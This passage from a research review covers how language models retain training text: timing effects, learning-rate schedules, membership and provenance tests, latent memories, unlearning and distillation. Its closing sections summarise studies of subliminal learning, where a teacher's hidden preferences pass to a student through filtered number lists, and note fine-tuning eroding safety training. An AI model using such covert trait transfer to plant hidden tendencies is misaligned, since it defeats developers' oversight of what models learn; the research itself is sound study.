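Pythia's developers shuffled its data, so the copies of a frequently repeated passage were scattered across training and some usually fell near the end. Wei and colleagues tested what happens when the copies are confined to one part of training. They trained six models with a billion weights each on 100 billion tokens, or 48,000 steps. The planted texts appeared only in the first or second half of training for two of the models, and only in one quarter for the other four.

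Even passages with 256 copies were no longer memorised by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter. They had appeared about once every 47 steps for 12,000 steps and then not at all for 36,000. In all four runs that confined the copies to one quarter of training, checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps show memorisation of these passages rising while the copies appear, peaking when they stop, and then falling. When all the copies appeared in the last quarter, the finished model memorised more, and reproduced more word for word, than a model that saw them throughout training.

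This is the most direct evidence that order matters, because the researchers controlled the order. It may also explain why Biderman and colleagues saw no effect. They asked whether the position of each individual sequence mattered, but moving one copy of a passage changes little if dozens of others are scattered through the training data.

Forgetting may also explain part of the dilution that Wei and colleagues found when they planted the same texts in a corpus five times as large. The planted texts made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger, and the average number per batch fell from 17 to 3.4. Training on the larger corpus also took about 238,500 steps instead of 48,000. If 16 copies of a passage are placed at random, the last one comes on average about 2,800 steps before the end of the shorter run and 14,000 before the end of the longer one. The larger corpus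 therefore both lowered the concentration of copies and left more steps for forgetting after the last one, and comparing the two finished models can't separate these effects.

For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the next table shows how well a simple membership test based on loss detected passages from little-read books. Each figure is the chance that the test ranks a random planted passage above a random passage the model never trained on.

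| Copies in 500 billion tokens | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% |

The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies to reach 73%. A single copy was barely detectable in either model, although this test did not use a reference model to measure how difficult each passage was. An effect on stricter measures takes more copies. In the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a measurably lower loss, but an effect on word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16 copies.

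### Facts and the wording that carries them

A model may lose the wording of a text and keep a fact from it, or the reverse. Biderman and colleagues asked Pythia checkpoints trivia questions. For each question, they counted how often the people, places and things in the question and its answer had appeared together in the training data up to that point. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy began to rise with this count after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. Smaller models mostly showed no such link at any stage. On multiplication questions, the accuracy gap between the most common 10% of numbers and the least common 10% widened as training went on. These results are correlations, and common facts may also be easier to infer from other facts.

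Wei and colleagues tested this more directly with invented biographies. For one pair of models, they reworded each biography every time it appeared in the training data. When the prompt gave every other detail about a person, the larger of the two picked the correct missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on identical copies. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on varied wording did better, provided each biography had appeared many times. Measuring loss on the original sentences would miss some of what this model had learnt.

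Models can also recall some facts from a document more reliably than others. Models trained on identical copies could reproduce a person's email address from every type of prompt the researchers tried. They could complete a long identification code when given the full biography, but not when given only the name. Models trained on reworded versions of multiple-choice exam questions did no better than chance on the originals. Whether a fact seems to have survived therefore depends partly on how the question is asked. The timing experiments included the biographies, so the models lost nearly all the facts from the first quarter of training, as well as the exact wording.

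### One exposure, followed step by step

The most detailed measurements of single exposures come from a model with far more training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on another 50 billion. They repeated the second stage exactly, except that they replaced 0.135% of its tokens with their own documents. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's original.

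They paired documents matched for source, length and difficulty, then tossed a coin to decide which one of each pair to insert into the training data. They measured the effect of training on a document as how much better the new model predicted it than the original model did, minus the same improvement for its partner. The partners were essential because scientific papers that neither model had trained on still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, as a result of the new model training on other scientific papers. That is more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself.

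Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token at the end of the stage, making each token about 2.2% more likely. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, but documents varied so much that a test limited to 1% false alarms detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

The researchers then scored the same documents at every checkpoint, 1,000 steps apart. A document's effect was zero until it appeared in training, then jumped and later declined.

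| Steps since the document appeared | Share of the highest measured effect that remained |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 19% |

The true shares are lower because the first reading came on average 495 steps after training on the document and missed the real peak. The decline also slows. At the rate implied by the first row, about 3% of the effect would be left after 14,000 steps instead of 19%. The learning rate fell to zero during this stage, which probably explains some of the slowing, so the curve may not apply to the long middle of pretraining.

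Comparing early and late documents only in the finished model would hide this forgetting. Documents from the first 4,000 steps had a peak effect of 0.084 and kept 21% of it, while documents from after step 20,000 had a peak of 0.022 and kept 82%, so both groups ended at about 0.018. Early documents had a larger peak effect because the learning rate was higher, but they then had longer to lose it. Biderman and colleagues tested only finished models, so a similar cancellation could have hidden some of the effect of training order in Pythia. The cancellation can't have been complete, because Lesci and colleagues still found that recent text had an advantage in Pythia.

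The effects of repeated copies added up almost exactly. Eight copies of a scientific paper had about seven times the effect of one, and 32 copies about 31 times. However, these copies all fell within 24,000 steps. The famous lyric's 300 copies would be about 4,700 steps apart, so their combined effect depends on how much of each copy's effect lasts. If each copy's effect vanished after 25,000 steps, only the last five or so would count. If it levelled off at 5% of its peak, the 300 copies together would leave about 15 times the peak effect of one. The plateau that Lesci and colleagues found suggests that the effect levels off rather than vanishes, but the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated ended after 23,852 steps, just before that plateau begins.

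## Why the timing of data affects how much of it is kept

Banaei and colleagues followed single documents through training and found that a document's position in training affected both the size of its initial effect and how much of that effect survived. Bergsma and colleagues propose a mechanism. Weights trained with AdamW are a running average of past updates, and the learning rate and weight decay determine how much each update counts.

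### Weights as a running average

The AdamW update, as given earlier, is

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,u_t .$$

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that this has the form of a moving average. With $\alpha = \eta\lambda$ and $x_t = -u_t/\lambda$, it becomes

$$\theta_t = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,x_t .$$

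The new weights are a mixture of the old weights, with share $1-\alpha$, and the latest rescaled update, with share $\alpha$. Each later step multiplies an update's share by $1-\alpha$ again. At a constant learning rate, the share falls to about 37% of its starting value after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which Wang and Aitchison call the timescale of the average. Dividing by the number of steps $T$ gives the timescale as a fraction of the whole run:

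$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T} .$$

A higher learning rate, stronger weight decay or a longer run makes $\tau$ smaller, so the final weights depend more on recent data. For a fixed amount of data, larger batches make $\tau$ larger because the run has fewer steps. At their peak learning rates, the DeepSeek and NVIDIA runs described earlier have a $\tau$ of about 0.09 and 0.02, respectively. If the learning rates had stayed at their peaks, the average would mostly have covered the last tenth of training for DeepSeek and the last few per cent for NVIDIA.

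In practice the rate changes during training. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, extended the average to this case. The coefficient of update $i$ in the final weights is

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1-\eta_j\lambda) .$$

The first part is the update's share when the optimiser made it, and the product is the fraction of that share that remains after the later steps. These coefficients and the coefficient of the starting weights sum to one. Lowering the learning rate late in training therefore reduces the shares of late updates and raises those of earlier ones.

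### A worked example

Let $\hat t = i/T$ be an update's position in the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With a constant learning rate, its coefficient relative to that of the last update is very nearly

$$e^{-(1-\hat t)/\tau} .$$

For $\tau = 0.3$, an update halfway through training has $e^{-0.5/0.3}$, or about 19%, of the last update's weight. An update 10% of the way through has about 5%.

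Now let the rate fall in a straight line from its peak to zero, with $\tau$ calculated from the peak rate. The update's initial share is proportional to $1-\hat t$, and the learning rates still to come add up to a triangle with area $(1-\hat t)^2/2$. The coefficient is therefore proportional to

$$(1-\hat t)\; e^{-(1-\hat t)^2/(2\tau)} ,$$

which is largest at $\hat t = 1-\sqrt{\tau}$. For $\tau = 0.3$ that is about 45% of the way through training. The table gives each coefficient as a percentage of the largest one under the same schedule.

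| Position in training | Constant learning rate | Rate falling linearly to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 88% |
| 45% | 16% | 100% |
| 75% | 43% | 68% |
| 90% | 72% | 30% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

A lyric that appears 99% of the way through training has almost the largest possible share under the first schedule and almost none under the second, even though the lyric and the rest of the data are the same in both cases.

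Banaei and colleagues found that early and late documents had nearly equal final effects when the learning rate fell linearly to zero, and they warn that a different schedule would make the effects unequal. With a constant rate, early documents would no longer get a larger initial update, so late documents should have the larger final effect.

### Testing the finished model on its old batches

To measure what a model retains from each point in training, Bergsma and colleagues take the finished model and calculate its loss on every training batch, in the original order. They call the result the training re-evaluation curve:

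$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\, \theta_T) ,$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ are the final weights. The batches are random samples of the same data, so after smoothing they should be equally difficult. If the model retained all of them equally, the curve would be flat. Where it has kept nothing specific to a batch, its loss there should match its loss on unseen text of the same kind. The gap below that level therefore estimates the average counterfactual memorisation of the batch. The curve describes a position in training, though, and an individual lyric at that position may be far from the average.

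Bergsma and colleagues computed 578 of these curves while varying the optimiser settings, and trained another 41 models to test where to put particular data. The models had between 111 million and 3.9 billion weights. In one set of runs at 610 million weights, they changed $\tau$ through the batch size, the learning rate or the weight decay. Runs with the same $\tau$ had nearly the same curve shape, whichever setting had produced it. The curve shape for a model with 3.3 billion weights also matched that for one with 111 million, although the larger model used about 1,000 times as much computation. A larger $\tau$ moved the low point earlier, as the averaging account predicts.

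Some other settings mattered less. Changing how AdamW averages gradients over recent steps hardly affected the curve's shape, even when the researchers switched off momentum. Training on more tokens per weight moved the low point slightly later and made it shallower. The pattern broke down at one very large batch size, well beyond the point where bigger batches stop being efficient. All of these runs used AdamW. The same algebra applies to a version of Muon with weight decay, but the experiments don't establish that its curves behave the same way.

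The re-evaluation curve can reach its low point well before the end of training. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The coefficients dropped by the same factor and the re-evaluation curve rose, while the ordinary training loss, measured on each new batch as it arrived, kept falling. Someone watching only the ordinary loss might conclude that the last 30% of training was the best place for valuable data.

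Bergsma and colleagues tested this by training ten models on 50 billion tokens each. Each model received the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. The model that received this text where the re-evaluation curve was lowest, before the learning rate dropped, predicted unseen code best. The lowest point on the curve was also the best position under two schedules in which the learning rate declined gradually, although it came later in training. Under all three schedules, only the best position beat spreading the code evenly through training.

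The account may also explain a result that Meta reported for Llama 3. Ending training with school mathematics problems helped the version with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. In the larger model, this final phase lasted 40 million tokens, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The coefficients for those steps are close to zero. But Bergsma and colleagues didn't retrain the model with the problems placed earlier, and a model that large may have had little left to gain from them.

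### Why early data counts for less than its coefficient

The coefficients alone predict too early a low point. In the placement test where the learning rate fell to zero, the published settings give a $\tau$ of about 0.1, so the largest coefficient comes at roughly 70% of training, but the measured curve was lowest in the last tenth. Bergsma and colleagues saw the same problem with a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell. Each rise produced a peak in the coefficients, but the early peaks barely showed in the curve.

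The average adds up the updates as if they were fixed, but in training each update depends on the weights at the time. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge this simplification in *Straight to Zero*. An early update may make up a large share of the final weights and still do little to improve the final model's performance on the batch that produced it.

They propose that this happens because the model moves across each batch's loss surface, which is the loss that each possible setting of the weights would give on that batch. At step 100, an update moves the weights towards a nearby region of low loss. Training on other batches then moves the weights elsewhere, and by step 1,000 the nearest region of low loss may lie in another direction. In that case, the old update is still part of the weights but no longer points towards the nearest low region.

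Bergsma and colleagues work this out for a single weight and a bowl-shaped loss. Suppose $\theta^*$ is the value that would now suit batch $t$ best. The batch's old update contributes

$$c_t\,\kappa_t\,r_t\,\theta^*$$

to the final weight, where $\kappa_t$ is a positive scaling factor and $r_t$ compares the old target with the new one. If the target hasn't moved, $r_t$ is 1 and a larger coefficient helps, up to the point where the weight reaches its target. If the target has moved to the other side of zero, $r_t$ is negative and a larger coefficient makes the loss on the batch worse.

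The best evidence for this comes from two models with 3.9 billion weights. They trained on the same data with identical settings, so their updates had identical coefficients. One started from random weights and the other from a model that had already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The second model's curve followed the coefficients closely, while the first model's curve followed them only near the end, after its weights had moved much further. If averaging alone explained the curves, both would have had the same shape.

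To correct for this movement, the researchers multiply the coefficient by a factor that is small early in training and reaches 1 at the end. Their prediction for the curve, scaled so that 1 means no retention, is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}(\hat t) = 1 - c(\hat t)^{\,p}\;\hat t^{\,m} .$$

They fix $p$ at 0.5 and fit $m$ to measured curves. With a larger $m$, early data loses its effect faster. In the worked example with a rate falling to zero, the coefficient peaked at 45% of training. Setting $m = 1$ moves the predicted low point to about 73%, and $m = 5$ moves it to about 91%.

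Bergsma and colleagues used models with 111 million weights to fit a rule that predicts $m$ from only $\tau$ and the number of training tokens per weight. On models with 610 million to 3.3 billion weights, the correlation between the predicted and measured curves was above 0.98. With a single value of $m$ for every run, the correlation was 0.84 at 610 million weights. Correlation depends only on the curves' shapes, so the formula predicts where retention is greatest but not how great it is. The bowl-shaped model gives a reason to expect some correction, but the form $\hat t^{\,m}$ was chosen because it fits.

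### Retaining a batch and learning from it

Low loss on an old batch indicates that the model has retained something about that batch, but it doesn't measure how the batch affected other outputs. For instance, a lyric might help teach a model how rhyme works and so improve its predictions for every lyric. Re-evaluation would not detect this contribution, because the loss on unseen lyrics would fall too.

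The code experiment suggests that the two are related when the schedule stays the same, since code placed at the low point also helped most with unseen code. This relation did not hold when the researchers compared different learning rates. They continued training the 3.9-billion-weight model for 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text either halfway through or at the end. Inserting it halfway, where the curve was low, gave better results on unseen mathematics at all three learning rates they tried. But the highest rate produced the deepest dip in the curve and the worst results on unseen mathematics. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that the high rate made the model memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

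### How developers' choices favour some data

Developers choose a learning-rate schedule to improve the model, but the schedule also affects which data counts most. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the learning rate as an implicit weight on each training sample in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, which were either shuffled or sorted so that the best text came last. With a constant rate and an average of the last six checkpoints, sorting raised the average benchmark score from 49.9% to 51.0%. With a standard schedule that lowered the rate almost to zero, sorting reduced the score from 50.6% to 50.3%.

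*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a similar reversal from more than 250 runs. A fixed amount of mathematical text either arrived in one block at the end or started earlier, mixed with web pages. Starting earlier gave a lower loss on unseen mathematics if the learning rate fell throughout this period, but the final block did better if the rate stayed constant. These experiments measure learning rather than retention of particular texts, but they support the idea that how well a position works depends on the learning rate schedule.

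Timing may affect repeated text differently from text seen once. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), when the learning rate started falling earlier, models' loss on unseen text began to rise after fewer repetitions. The paper suggests this may be because models fit repeated samples more closely when the rate is low. If so, a low rate late in training could weaken the trace of a lyric seen once but strengthen that of a lyric seen many times.

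A developer could in theory flatten the re-evaluation curve with a suitable learning-rate schedule. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the learning rate would have to fall very quickly, and such schedules have produced worse models. Some forgetting seems useful, because early updates come from a model that was still poor. The best $\tau$ also shrinks as developers train on more tokens per weight, so longer runs should forget a larger fraction of their data.

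Shuffling places individual web pages at random, but developers choose which collections to save for the later stages. Many save mathematics, code and other text they consider valuable, while most songs and news articles probably come with the general web data. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that developers could also place text they don't want the model to retain away from the low point, though they haven't tested this. Two publishers could supply archives of equal size and quality that leave very different traces in the model, which would affect any payment based on those traces.

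## What remains after fine-tuning, further training and distillation

The measurements so far follow a text's trace through pretraining, but few people use a model that has only been pretrained. Its developer fine-tunes it, other companies may download it and fine-tune it again, and some train new models on its output. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that something specific to the original run survives later training. Its tests look for a trace of the order in which a model saw its training texts.

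### A trace of the training order

Models tend to predict texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early on. A developer who suspects that another company's model is a fine-tuned copy of its own can test whether that model shows this pattern on texts from the developer's training run.

1. The developer draws a random sample of its training texts and looks up when each one appeared.
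2. It obtains the probability that the suspect model gives to each text.
3. It divides this by the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. It ranks the texts by this ratio and by their position in training, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings.
5. It compares $\rho$ with the correlations that random shuffles of the positions would give.

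The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one. In practice the developer can skip the shuffles, because for $n$ texts the quantity

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

follows a known distribution whenever the suspect model is unrelated. The reference model is optional, but it reduces the number of texts needed about tenfold.

The test works only if the developer shuffled its training data at random. A model from a separate run can then match the order only by chance, even if it trained on the same texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues used the test to show that one Pythia model was probably mislabelled. The model is documented as trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its predictions followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

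They applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. Their loss on pretraining text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the typical probability of the right token had fallen from about 5% to 1% or less. Two other OLMo models went through their data once and then trained on reshuffled data for another 544 billion and 2,300 billion tokens. The test still detected the order of the first pass, with p-values below $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-4}$ respectively.

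The correlations behind these results are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. The next table shows what such correlations mean for a large sample and for a single pair of texts. The last column gives the chance that the text with the higher ratio came later, assuming roughly normal data.

| Correlation | p-value from 1,000 texts | p-value from 1,000,000 texts | Correct guesses about one pair |
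|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 50.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 50.03% |

With a correlation of 0.01, position in training accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the variation between texts. The trace is clear in aggregate because averaging over a million texts cancels nearly all the other variation. A single lyric can't be averaged this way, so the test would give practically the same result if the developer had left that lyric out of the training data. A positive result therefore can't establish that the lyric still has an effect.

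A negative result is also hard to interpret because the test measures only differences between early and late texts. If all texts left equally strong traces, the correlation would be zero no matter how strong the traces were. Banaei and colleagues found that a learning rate that falls linearly to zero can nearly equalise the traces, so this schedule could weaken the test without making the model forget more.

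The test is much weaker when the developer has only text that the suspect model wrote. One version counts how many eight-token sequences in that text also occur in each training batch, then checks whether matches are more common in later batches. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the requirement at several hundred thousand tokens, far more than any chatbot reply or social media post contains. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, they found a median p-value of 0.3 at 640,000 tokens and 0.025 at 1.28 million. After 43,000 more training steps, the median was 0.29 even with 19 million tokens.

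Another version needs only a few hundred tokens of text, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times on reshuffled data. The developer then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. In experiments with very small models, this stopped working once the other party had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the pretraining data contained.

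### Text that seems to come back

A trace of the order in which a model saw its training data can survive even if no single text can be recovered. A text that the model can no longer produce may be gone from the weights, or it may only have become hard to retrieve.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked complex passages that appeared only once in the training data of two models, a Pythia model with a billion weights and Amber, an open model with 7 billion. At each checkpoint they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the true continuation. In the Pythia model, the average count showed no clear trend between steps 10,000 and 43,000, but the counts for individual passages rose and fell. Some passages went from more than 50 edits at step 10,000 to fewer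 than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again.

Small random changes to the weights at step 10,000 also brought out such passages, but repeated sampling from the unchanged model did not. The same changes did not bring out passages the model hadn't yet trained on. Duan and colleagues conclude that the passages were in the weights all along, and that later training acts on them like random noise, which can expose or hide a passage.

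The comparison with unseen passages is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the "latent" passages because a later checkpoint could nearly reproduce them, but they didn't choose the unseen passages that way. A passage that the model was learning to produce from general knowledge would have ended up in the latent group. Two of the published examples are an automated reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system and a website disclaimer. Text like this tends to exist in many slightly different versions, and the researchers' filter for repeats detected only exact matches of 30 tokens or more.

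Stanford AI Lab's post *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a case where this explanation was right. A Pythia model could complete a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its training data, but so could an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model reached that text. The paper behind the post, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), reports further training of Pythia checkpoints with new sequences inserted at controlled frequencies. The models needed a substantial number of repetitions to reproduce a sequence, and the paper calls word-for-word memory of text seen once "likely an illusion".

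The most direct check on the latent memories would be to make the same random changes to an otherwise identical model trained without the passage. Training that second model takes a lot of compute, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a substitute that takes less and needs only the finished model. For now, the fluctuations that Duan and colleagues observed are good evidence that failing to produce a text at one checkpoint doesn't prove a model has lost it, but weaker evidence that the model learned the text from a single exposure.

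### Text that fine-tuning hides

The evidence for hidden memories is stronger for well-known books, since the training data probably contained many copies of them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of Llama-3.1-405B, for which Meta released both the pretrained weights and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. It measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words, over many attempts. The share reached 92% in the pretrained model and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-tuned version, close to the level the researchers expected without memorisation. After they fine-tuned that version again, on novels by a different author, the share rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

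The recovered text can't have come from the last round of fine-tuning, which didn't include the tested books. Instruction tuning had mostly changed how readily the model produced the text. This makes sense because instruction tuning lowers the loss on example replies, and a model can do that by no longer reciting novels in response to ordinary requests, without losing its ability to predict them.

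The headline percentages make the recall sound more complete than it was, because they count runs as short as five words and pool many attempts. In a breakdown for three commercial models fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But after the extra fine-tuning, the commercial models produced runs of more than 460 words, which chance or a good imitation of an author's style can't plausibly explain. Before it, the longest run from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 26 words.

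Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect as fine-tuning on modern fiction, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with pretraining, since the models had almost certainly trained on Woolf but not on the machine-written stories. But those stories probably also differ from published novels in style and difficulty. Fine-tuning on human-written literary fiction from after the models were trained would separate the two explanations.

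The result fits a wider tendency of fine-tuned models to return to their pretrained behaviour. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, and that mixing pretraining data back into fine-tuning revives knowledge from pretraining. A rights holder who tests only a model's released chat version could therefore greatly underestimate what its weights contain.

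### Unlearning and never having learned

Unlearning methods go further than instruction tuning and try to remove chosen texts from a trained model. Ideally, the resulting model would behave like one trained from scratch without those texts. Since no two models retrained this way would be identical, the realistic aim is a model that no test can distinguish from them as a group.

Most tests of unlearning check only whether the model still completes a text when given its usual opening. Stanford AI Lab describes a stricter test of three common methods, using 90 memorised sequences of at least 50 tokens. When the researchers varied the prompt slightly or started from a different point in the sequence, the models produced 10 to 15 more tokens of the original on average. In one example, a model that no longer continued a Shakespeare sonnet from its opening lines could still finish it from a later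 line.

Part of the difficulty is that memorised text isn't stored in one place. The same researchers altered the model's internal state at individual words of a prompt and checked whether the memorised continuation changed. Some memorised words depended on the prompt, while others depended only on the words just before them, as they would in ordinary prose. The model seemed to store certain words and fill in the rest with its general knowledge of English. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, likewise found that memorised text becomes entangled with general language ability when it resembles natural prose. They propose changing the training process so that memorised text collects in a separate part of the network, where it would be easier to remove.

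A model that has learned to suppress a lyric may answer a request for it just as a model that never trained on it would, but the two can still differ. Fine-tuning on unrelated material may bring the lyric back in the first model, but not in the second, which never learned it. The first model may also have a higher loss on the lyric than the second. Some unlearning methods deliberately raise the loss on the target text, but a model that had never trained on a rhyming chorus would still predict parts of it fairly well. An unusually high loss can therefore reveal that a model was trained to forget the lyric.

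Testing for these differences requires an otherwise identical model that never trained on the text, and none is available for commercial models. The matched models from Wei and colleagues include one, so a researcher can apply an unlearning method to the model trained on the planted texts and compare the result with the other model. Knowing how many copies of each text were in the training data would also help the researcher distinguish failures of the method from differences in how strongly the model had memorised each text before unlearning.

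### What a student model takes from its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start from different weights and never be trained on the teacher's data, in which case that data can affect it only through the teacher's outputs. Those outputs can be finished text (hard distillation) or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position (soft distillation).

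Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much memorised text passes from teacher to student. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web texts, then distilled the teacher into students with 1.4 billion weights. As a baseline, they fine-tuned a model of the students' size directly on the same texts. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

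| Model | Share of the million texts memorised |
|---|---|
| Teacher, 12 billion weights | 0.33% |
| Baseline, 1.4 billion weights | 0.17% |
| Student, soft distillation | 0.07% |
| Student, hard distillation | 0.07% |

The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the baseline had not. The soft-distilled student reproduced only 18 of these, and the hard-distilled student reproduced 50. Most of what either student memorised was easily compressed text that the baseline had also memorised.

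These figures don't show that distillation prevents memorised text from passing from teacher to student. In the soft version, the student trained on the original texts and used the teacher only for its targets. In the hard version, it trained on the first 50 tokens of each original followed by the teacher's continuation. For the 1,955 texts, that continuation began with the exact 50 tokens later used as the correct answer in the test. The student therefore trained on those passages word for word, yet it reproduced fewer than 3% of them. A small model's limited ability to memorise probably explains much of this, and a larger student might retain more.

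A study of machine translation found the opposite. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared students trained on a teacher's translations with models of the same size trained on the original translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly, even though they had not trained on them directly. They also showed 57% more extractive memorisation and hallucinated more often. Borkar and colleagues note the disagreement. The two studies differ in task, models and measures, so neither shows how much memorisation students inherit in general.

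Both studies count texts that a student can reproduce. A lyric seen once by the teacher would usually have a far smaller effect, and hard distillation could block that effect completely. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, the lyric changes a passage only if it changes which token ranks first. If the teacher samples tokens according to their probabilities, small effects can get through but are hard to trace. Suppose that removing the lyric would shift a millionth of the probability at each token. Teachers trained with and without the lyric could then write about a million identical tokens from matched random draws before they first differed. After that, the rest of the passage might differ for reasons that have little to do with the lyric.

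### Traits passed through unrelated text

A student can also pick up a general tendency from outputs that don't appear to express it, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student fine-tuned only on these numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

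Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It was strongest when the addition was of medium size. The effect also depended on the surrounding prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same introductory instructions as the fine-tuning, but in only 13% when the test had no such instructions. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

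Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect without LoRA in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, so LoRA can't be a general requirement. Nief and colleagues used models at least 25 times as large, so both results may be right for their own settings. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. The table compares students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

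| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurs but is usually small. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after so much training on numbers that the student had become worse at ordinary language. Soft distillation was more consistent. When the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

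Part of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. In sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the measured difference between biased and neutral predictions. But filtering out a few tokens may not be enough to stop the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a test that excluded the first token at which the teacher departed from the untrained student in each example. The transfer was weaker but still grew from 1.1 to 7.1 on the paper's scale as the number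 of examples rose from 10,000 to 60,000.

The most important result for tracing influence is that two sets of documents can affect a teacher similarly but its student quite differently. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that presented bears as people's favourite animal, varying only how the documents expressed this. When the statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher became about equally biased but passed on much less of the bias. Writing them in the first person made the teacher more biased and the student less biased. We therefore can't assume that a text's measured effect on the teacher carries over to the student.

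These experiments mostly involve small models and simple preferences that researchers repeated across many documents. They make it plausible that a large body of work, such as thousands of songs in one style, could influence a student model that never trained on any of it, but they give no reason to expect a detectable effect from one song.

### Whether a duty could follow the data into later models

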